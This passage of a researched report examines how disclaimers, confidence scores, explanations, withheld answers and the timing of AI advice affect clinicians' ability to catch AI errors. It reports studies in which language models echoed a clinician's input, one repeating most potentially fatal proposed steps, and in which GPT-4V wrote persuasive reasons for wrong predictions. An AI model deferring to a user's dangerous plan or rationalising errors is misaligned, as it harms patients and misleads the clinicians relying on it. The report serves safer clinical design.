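Specific warnings can also fail because people don't mind the problem. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which some writers were warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI-written paragraphs, and the warnings did not reliably change that rate. The writers may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose. A busy clinician could likewise accept some distortion in a draft note, though presumably not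 a wrong dose.

Specific warnings are best suited to errors that clinicians often miss but can check quickly, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in AI discharge documents. Clinicians left most of these uncorrected. A notice beside each expansion, with the original abbreviation and a link to the source note, would show them what to check and where to find it. This is more than a disclaimer and would still need testing, but it would help with more of the steps in catching an error than a line at the bottom of the page.

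### Disclaimers as legal protection

An organisation may want a disclaimer in the hope of limiting its liability, and its lawyers may be satisfied once the text is on the screen, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A safety team should care whether the disclaimer reduces the number of errors that get through.

Disclaimers may give organisations less legal protection than they hope. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. As Blanchard and colleagues describe, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The decision did not depend on a disclaimer, so it doesn't settle how much a clear one would have protected the airline. But it suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility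 for a wrong answer by arguing that the customer should have looked up the right one.

Professionals who use AI can also be held responsible for its errors. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing AI-invented citations without checking them. Reis and colleagues note that doctors remain liable for what happens to their patients, whether or not they used AI. A notice that tells a doctor to verify everything may therefore help the vendor shift blame to the doctor without making the errors any easier to find.

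### The case for keeping them

None of this is a good reason to remove disclaimers. They have almost no downside, and Bo's participants spent little extra time on advice that carried one. Some users, especially new ones, may not know that a fluent answer can be false. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to engage more critically. The experiments give that claim only weak support, but they don't rule out a small benefit, which could prevent a lot of harm across millions of users.

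The evidence is also better for some kinds of message than for others. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, but they also cite other work that found little effect. Advice to see a doctor has a great advantage over advice to verify an answer because the patient doesn't have to find the error. The same advice is useless to clinicians because they are the professionals it tells people to consult.

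## Do confidence scores, explanations and withheld answers help people catch errors?

In experiments, confidence displays, explanations and withheld answers have more often changed how much people trust the AI than helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. All three are still sensible ideas. A confidence display is any number, colour or wording that tells users how sure the system is. Unlike a general disclaimer, it can change from one answer to the next, so it could show people which answers to doubt. Explanations could do the same by exposing bad reasoning, and a system could withhold the answers it is most likely to get wrong.

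### What a calibrated score can show

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers that a calibrated system marks 80%, 80% are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calibrated system gives 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

A doctor who checks all 100 answers marked 60% and accepts the rest will catch at most 40 errors and miss 45. More than half of the errors have the high score because the system gives that score far more often. The scores also don't indicate how much harm an error could cause. If the 40 low-scoring errors concern mild rashes and the 45 high-scoring ones concern drug doses, the doctor will miss the more dangerous errors.

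A score can be calibrated without being useful. This system is right 91.5% of the time, so it could print "91.5%" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Many real systems are not calibrated. Li and Steyvers (2026) note in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence. Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. Researchers group the answers by score, find the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the 900 answers marked 95% were right only 85% of the time, and the 100 marked 60% were still right 60% of the time, the error would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

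An AI system can also be much less accurate in a hospital than in the laboratory and still state high confidence. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that had done well on laboratory images but was right about only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations. In one examination, it missed an abnormality with a stated confidence of 99.3%. When the AI was right, the accuracy of the 94 radiographers and students rose from 49.2% to 62.6% after they saw its feedback. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The confidence score always came with a diagnosis, so we can't tell how much the score alone influenced them.

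### How people read the scores

Even an accurate confidence score can mislead people who misunderstand it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight young Americans mock-ups of a chatbot with labels such as "85% confident" and asked what they meant. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

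Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but the differences matter because someone who thinks the system has already checked its work has little reason to look for errors. If 85% is the chance that an answer is right, about one in seven answers with that score is wrong.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a high-confidence or low-confidence message. The researchers assigned these messages regardless of whether the answer was right.

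On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence messages were unrelated to whether the answers were right, yet they affected ratings about as much as correctness did. High confidence raised ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so the messages changed how much people trusted the answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Messages that tracked accuracy would have moved ratings in the right direction, but probably not very far.

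More detailed displays have not clearly worked better than simple ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 lay people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against each answer, with a score for each claim. A fourth saw the answers with uncertain words shaded red. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

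| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of claims | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading the uncertain words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People agreed more with both right and wrong answers, and none of the displays significantly improved accuracy. In Bo's experiment, similar highlighting instead reduced reliance on right and wrong advice alike.

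The shading may have failed because it measures how predictable the wording is, not whether it is accurate. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the display shades less probable words in darker red. It can therefore flag a harmless choice between two synonyms and miss a false dose that the model rated as highly probable. Users may also have taken unshaded words as approved, although the experiment did not test this.

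The diagram had a different side effect, which was to reduce checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer from the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. Their accuracy was not measurably lower, but the questions were so hard that checking may not have helped much. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions wrong. If checking were easier, a display that discouraged it could do more harm.

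### Can people learn to correct a biased score?

If a system always overstates its confidence, people might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's guess about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that guess. They decided whether the AI was right, then immediately found out. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

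| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong guesses at first and 19% by the end, while still accepting 92% of the right ones. Reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people still got no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

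Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

*log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence*

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. The number b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A person with those values expects the AI to be right 65% of the time when its stated confidence is 50%, and 89% of the time when it is 90%.

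After each round, the person compares the result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with what they expected. They change b by a fraction of the difference, and w by a fraction of the difference multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. Suppose both fractions are 0.1 and the AI is wrong at 90% confidence. The difference is −0.89, so b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49. When the AI next states 90%, the person expects it to be right 83% of the time. A confident mistake therefore changes the person's expectations more than an uncertain one.

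With the standard scores, d′, which measures how well people tell right output from wrong, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, a large improvement. But the conditions were ideal for learning. The scores separated right guesses from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time, and everyone was told immediately whether each guess was right. The AI was also wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If a clinical system were wrong 4% of the time, a doctor would have to review 625 outputs to see that many errors, and might never find out about some of them.

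Without feedback, people may learn very little from experience about when to trust an AI. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 UK adults viewed 15 skin images, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI. They did not see the true diagnoses, and their trust did not match the AI's performance any more closely as they went through the cases. Some displays were hard for anyone to interpret. One combined a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11, which meant that the AI's output pointed strongly to melanoma, but for an unfamiliar kind of image.

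Any correction that clinicians learn may also stop working when the vendor updates the model or the clinicians move to another hospital. The same sepsis score can mean different things at different hospitals, so a doctor who learned what a score of 30 meant at one might have to relearn it at the next. A score can help users tell right answers from wrong ones if the score itself separates the two and users regularly find out how it performed. Otherwise, it mostly raises or lowers their overall trust.

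### Heatmaps for clinicians

An explanation should give users more information than a score. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia from the wrong part of an X-ray, for example, a heatmap could reveal the mistake. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association. According to Physician's Weekly, they asked hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 clinicians took part, and half of them also saw explanations.

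Healthcare Dive reports that, compared with cases without AI, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps showing what the biased model was using reduced that loss by 2.3 points, to about nine, but the difference could be due to chance. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model.

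Heatmaps did not clearly help in other studies either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues, accuracy on examinations with an abnormality fell from about 66% to 58% after people saw the heatmaps, then rose to 72% when they saw the AI's diagnosis.

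A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but a model can rely on the right area and still misinterpret it. The heatmap then gives a clinician no reason to object and may even be reassuring. It can expose a model only when the model relied on the wrong area, and only to someone who knows which area is relevant.

### Written explanations for lay people and doctors

Language models can now explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, which is much easier to understand than a heatmap. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

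The lay people looked at 12 skin images and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the images. Participants saw its prediction in one of four forms. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed compared with when they answered without AI.

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
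|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia's article gives the figures for written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. Ten images at +13.4 and two at −21.1 average +7.65, which matches the overall figure, and relative changes would not average this way.

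Adding a written explanation to the prediction made right predictions help accuracy about 1.6 times as much and wrong ones hurt it about 1.4 times as much. This is roughly what would happen if people followed the AI more often. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right on five images out of six. If these effects held for other AI systems, explanations would beat bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though they would make its errors more harmful.

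Across all four displays, most of the gain in overall accuracy came from recognising harmless moles. Half of the images showed melanomas, so the reported averages imply that people became only about one point better at recognising these cancers.

The explanations were persuasive partly because they always supported the prediction. A separate AI system classified the image, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, then wrote reasons for whatever that system had predicted. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This may have been an accurate description, but it was poor evidence of cancer. An explanation helps people judge a diagnosis only if a wrong diagnosis would get a less convincing explanation. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the instructions to GPT-4V may also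 have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might do less harm.

The physicians had a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each image from a much wider range of skin conditions. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted its errors.

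That conclusion may be too generous, because few of the physicians' first diagnoses were right. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis had followed bad advice, but her accuracy stayed the same. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. This fits the earlier finding that experience reduces automation bias.

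Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable even if their first diagnoses are no better, because a doctor who knows when she may be wrong can ask a dermatologist.

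The experiment also varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged. Seeing the prediction first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share rose by 19 points, but this amounts to only about four people because the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19.

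The measure also works poorly for physicians. Someone who completely ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such images wrong 78% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. Xu and colleagues report that showing the AI first led to worse results when it was wrong, but that the order made no significant difference to overall final accuracy in either group. Going first plausibly gives the AI more influence even over physicians, but this experiment can't show how much.

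### When explanations work, and what links can add

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With explanations from ChatGPT-5, these rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, so the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just increase their trust in the AI.

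In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations did not help. People who saw them corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. In another test, which had 27 participants, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate.

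The difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the question. An explanation that mentions an irregular border on a mole is useful only to someone who can judge whether the border is irregular and whether it matters. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the errors uncorrected. But the pattern fits the evidence on clinicians, who cope better with errors they can easily verify.

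Links to sources also make errors easier to catch. A model that gets a fact wrong may give an equally wrong explanation, whereas a patient's record or a published guideline is independent evidence. Links save time too. A doctor with two minutes to check a draft can check two statements if finding each note takes a minute, or 12 if opening each link takes ten seconds. The links NYU added to its drafts of hospital summaries have this advantage, although links can't show what a draft leaves out.

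However, links help people catch errors only if they open them. Warren and colleagues included source icons in some of their screenshots, where nobody could click on them, and the icons still produced slightly more trust than percentage scores did. An unopened source can therefore make people trust an answer more, whether or not it supports what the AI wrote. Some of the people they interviewed had also followed links to pages that did not exist.

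Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which checking sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an AI, though some overreliance remained. Their interviewees preferred short excerpts showing exactly which part of a source supported a claim. These seem better than a bare link because users can see the evidence without leaving the page. Of these displays, sources have the strongest case for helping users tell correct answers from wrong ones, but clinicians still need to test them with known errors in real drafts.

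### Withheld answers

If people struggle to reject wrong answers, perhaps the system should not show those answers. In selective prediction, the system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and tells the user it has done so. Developers usually test this design by simulation. They collect decisions from people and from the AI separately, then calculate how well the two would perform together if people decided all the withheld cases. This assumes that people who know the AI has withheld its answer will decide exactly as they would without any AI.

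*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The patients again had failing breathing, and could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of them or none. Clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics to remove excess fluid for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100.

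Half the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". They also withheld a few correct scores, because no real system could identify its errors perfectly. The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions where the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
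|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Missed treatments are given as a share of the cases that needed treatment, and needless treatments as a share of the cases that did not. Withholding the incorrect scores brought needless treatments back almost to the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Overall accuracy was 55% with scores withheld and 62% without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

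If the message had only made clinicians more reluctant to treat, needless treatments should have fallen too. The same d′ formula can measure how well clinicians separated patients who needed a treatment from those who did not. Their d′ was about 0.75 without AI, 0.10 with wrong scores and 0.43 with scores withheld. If they had kept a d′ of 0.75 and only treated fewer patients, a missed-treatment rate of 42% would have come with a needless-treatment rate of about 29%, not the observed 41%. The message therefore seems to have made their decisions worse as well as more cautious, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

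Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why "the model defers to you" wasn't neutral, but did not test either. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have remembered this when a patient's screen showed a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia. The visible scores may also have brought those conditions to mind more easily, so that clinicians thought less about the one without a score.

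Alternatively, the clinicians may have been tired or hurrying by the time they reached the cases with AI, since the cases without it always came first. This would not explain why needless treatments stayed level, unless hurried clinicians also became less inclined to treat. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher when scores were withheld than without AI, compared with two points higher among those who had. That may mean people can learn to interpret a deferral correctly. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

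In this task, a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one, because delaying antibiotics for someone with pneumonia can be fatal. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see withholding as a partial improvement over showing the wrong scores, and would overlook that it did not reduce missed treatments.

Selective prediction could still be worthwhile if the remaining predictions helped enough. The researchers classed 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, about 21%, as likely to mislead. If withholding them lowered accuracy on those decisions by seven points, the other predictions would have to raise accuracy on theirs by about 1.8 points to offset the loss. The standard AI in the 2023 study added 2.9 points, so a small net gain is possible, but this calculation doesn't show whether the additional errors would be the dangerous kind.

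A real system would also have to predict which of its answers were wrong. In the example with 1,000 answers, withholding every answer marked 60% would remove 40 errors and 60 correct answers. Users would still see the 45 high-confidence errors, and might trust them more if they believed the system had already removed its doubtful answers.

Selective prediction shows users less wrong AI output, but it doesn't make them better at judging the output they see, and it can change how they decide when a prediction is withheld. One alternative is to hide all of a patient's scores whenever any of them is doubtful, so that a missing score can't look like a negative result beside the others. This would also hide some useful predictions, but Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of the input from the AI or none of it. In that experiment,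 withholding predictions did reduce the harm from wrong ones.

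## Should the AI speak before or after the clinician has decided?

Designers can limit an AI's influence on clinicians by withholding its doubtful answers or by changing when clinicians see its answers. Clinicians who decide first usually follow less of the AI's wrong advice, but they also tend to follow less of its correct advice. The better order therefore depends on whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate, and on what the clinician can do when they disagree.

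### Five places for an AI

| Position | How it works | Error it invites | Who is left to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion | The clinician reads the AI's answer before analysing the case | The clinician adopts a wrong answer | The same clinician, already influenced by it |
| Simultaneous aid | The AI's marks or scores appear beside the scan or record | The clinician believes a false mark or overlooks an unmarked problem | The same clinician, looking where the marks point |
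| Second reader | The AI answers after the clinician has decided | The clinician dismisses a correct objection | Whoever sees the patient next |
| Triage filter | The AI decides which cases people examine, or how many people examine them | The AI clears a sick patient | One reader instead of two, or nobody until symptoms appear |
| Background checker | The AI reviews the clinician's work and interrupts only over serious problems | The clinician takes silence as approval, or closes alerts unread | The same clinician, without a prompt |

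Many tools combine these positions. A screening programme, for example, can use the same AI to sort mammograms and to mark them. An AI-drafted discharge summary is a first opinion because the doctor reads it before writing anything. A second reader lets clinicians form their own judgement first, but it helps only if they are willing to change their minds. A triage filter can save the most work because people no longer review some cases, but they might have caught the filter's errors.

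### Experiments that changed the order

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers.

The screen showed a red triangle beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of these findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own opinion first. The AI rated findings just below and just above the cut-off almost equally likely, but radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of those just below it and 48% of those just above it. Those who gave their own opinion first reported 25% and 40%. The triangle itself seems to have influenced radiologists,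 and more so when they had not yet made up their minds.

Deciding before they saw the AI's output made the radiologists warier of it, but there is no sign that it made them better at judging it. The table covers the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, so the answers treated as correct are fairly reliable.

| | Disagreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | d′ |
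|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 62% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Decided first | 66% | 6% | 2.0 |

The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are nearly the same. Seeing the AI's output at once lowered accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and raised it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, showing the output at once would improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. These estimates are rough, and a hospital might still prefer to have clinicians decide first if the AI's errors were especially dangerous.

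The radiologists who went first also made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They found it useful for 17% of the images and the other group for 36%, though the difference could be due to chance. They were less likely to think it saved them time, even though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 doctors on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. The others first answered using only conventional resources, such as medical references and web searches, and averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%.

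The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference. Order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on those parts (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

These results are compatible with Fogliato's. In both experiments, the AI probably had more influence when people saw its advice first. Everett's AI scored 12 points higher than the doctors did without it, so more influence was likely to raise their scores. If the AI had been less accurate, more influence could have lowered them. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the advice, so their trial can't show which order better protects against a wrong answer.

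The trial's design may also have made order matter less. The AI compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and listed the evidence for and against each. Doctors who had answered first then had to revise or confirm their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so they took the second opinion much more seriously than the veterinary radiologists did.

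### Will people change their minds?

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may still change a correct answer. In the Swedish experiment with photographs of eardrums, participants answered first, then abandoned about half of their correct answers when the supposed AI disagreed. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also judged first, then moved on average 51% of the way from their own assessment to the AI's. They did so whether the advice would improve their assessment or make it worse, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

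The veterinary radiologists may have barely changed their answers because they were specialists doing familiar work, while many of the Swedish participants were unsure of the photographs from the start. The kind of answer may also matter. A pathologist can shift a numerical estimate slightly, but a radiologist who has called a finding absent has to reverse the decision. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

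An AI second reader may work better when clinicians can check a disagreement with another test instead of having to decide whether they or the AI is right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments 20 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with an AI's marks. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. On the five subtle ones, physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the AI's alert, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%).

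The 62% may be too high, because the answer options were confusing and 30% of all responses contradicted the physician's earlier answer. The study also included only correct AI outputs, so it can't show how many unnecessary scans false alarms would cause.

Other recent experiments on order give mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested trainee teachers with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. Those who judged first were less easily misled, but they also went through an extra review stage, so the order may not fully explain the difference. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who used an AI while working out a diagnosis did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards. Xu's experiment with skin images found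 no significant effect of order on overall accuracy either.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, lay participants said without prompting that they preferred the physician to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital might reasonably give that preference some weight when the two orders perform about equally well.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

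An AI's second opinion is worth less if the AI has already seen the doctor's opinion. Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of sampled cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had seen the doctor's answers, even though they had instructed it to analyse the case independently. The sample was small, with 29 cases for each order, but the difference is very large.

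*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's input changes AI recommendations, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight AI models. Each model first analysed the case alone, then saw it again with diagnoses and next steps attributed to a clinician. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it.

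GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's proposed steps that expert reviewers considered potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. A doctor who asks for a second opinion on a dangerous plan could therefore get the same error back and mistake it for confirmation.

One remedy is to have the AI analyse the case before the doctor answers but hide the result until afterwards, so that neither starts with the other's opinion. This is harder with real records, because the notes often already contain a doctor's suspicions. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy they had lost to misleading input, while preserving the benefit of expert input.

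### Cognitive forcing

Requiring clinicians to give their own answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a step added to make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with lay people. One made participants choose an answer before they saw the AI's, another showed the AI's advice only if they asked, and the third made them wait for it. Taken together, these steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI's recommendations.

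This protection took effort, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more, so these designs may help least the people who most need prompting to check the AI.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a newer study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The steps worked especially poorly for participants with a low need for cognition.

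Trials of cognitive forcing should also report how often people reject correct advice, since Fogliato's radiologists did so more often after committing to an answer.

A forcing step also needs to apply whether the clinician agrees or disagrees with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This might make them reconsider a mistake, but it would also make agreeing with the AI quicker. A busy radiologist could accept a false alarm to avoid writing an explanation. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove that incentive. It would also take more time, so it makes most sense for a few high-risk decisions.

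### Sorting mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI as a triage filter among about 106,000 women attending breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas, so the AI also served as a simultaneous aid.

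Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the new system missed. The trial therefore compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Its final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 with standard reading. These results show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse, but not that it did better.

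These results are strong evidence for this arrangement because they cover real patients and include cancers that screening missed. They don't show that a programme could leave low-scoring mammograms unread. Every woman in the trial had at least one human reader, who could catch a cancer that the AI had scored too low. The eye-tracking experiment with British readers suggests that seeing a low score may make that reader less alert, but the reader is still a safeguard.

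According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about and having clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, the AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. His plan would avoid that problem, but nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes, which can outnumber the mistakes it makes when unsure, even if its scores are calibrated. A hospital would need to keep sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the AI read alone, or it might never discover those errors.

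### A background checker in Nairobi

AI Consult is a background checker at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. An early version gave feedback only when they clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o reviews the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

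- A green tick means that the AI found no problem.
- A yellow bell means that it has moderate concerns, which the clinician can read or ignore.
- A red pop-up reports a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

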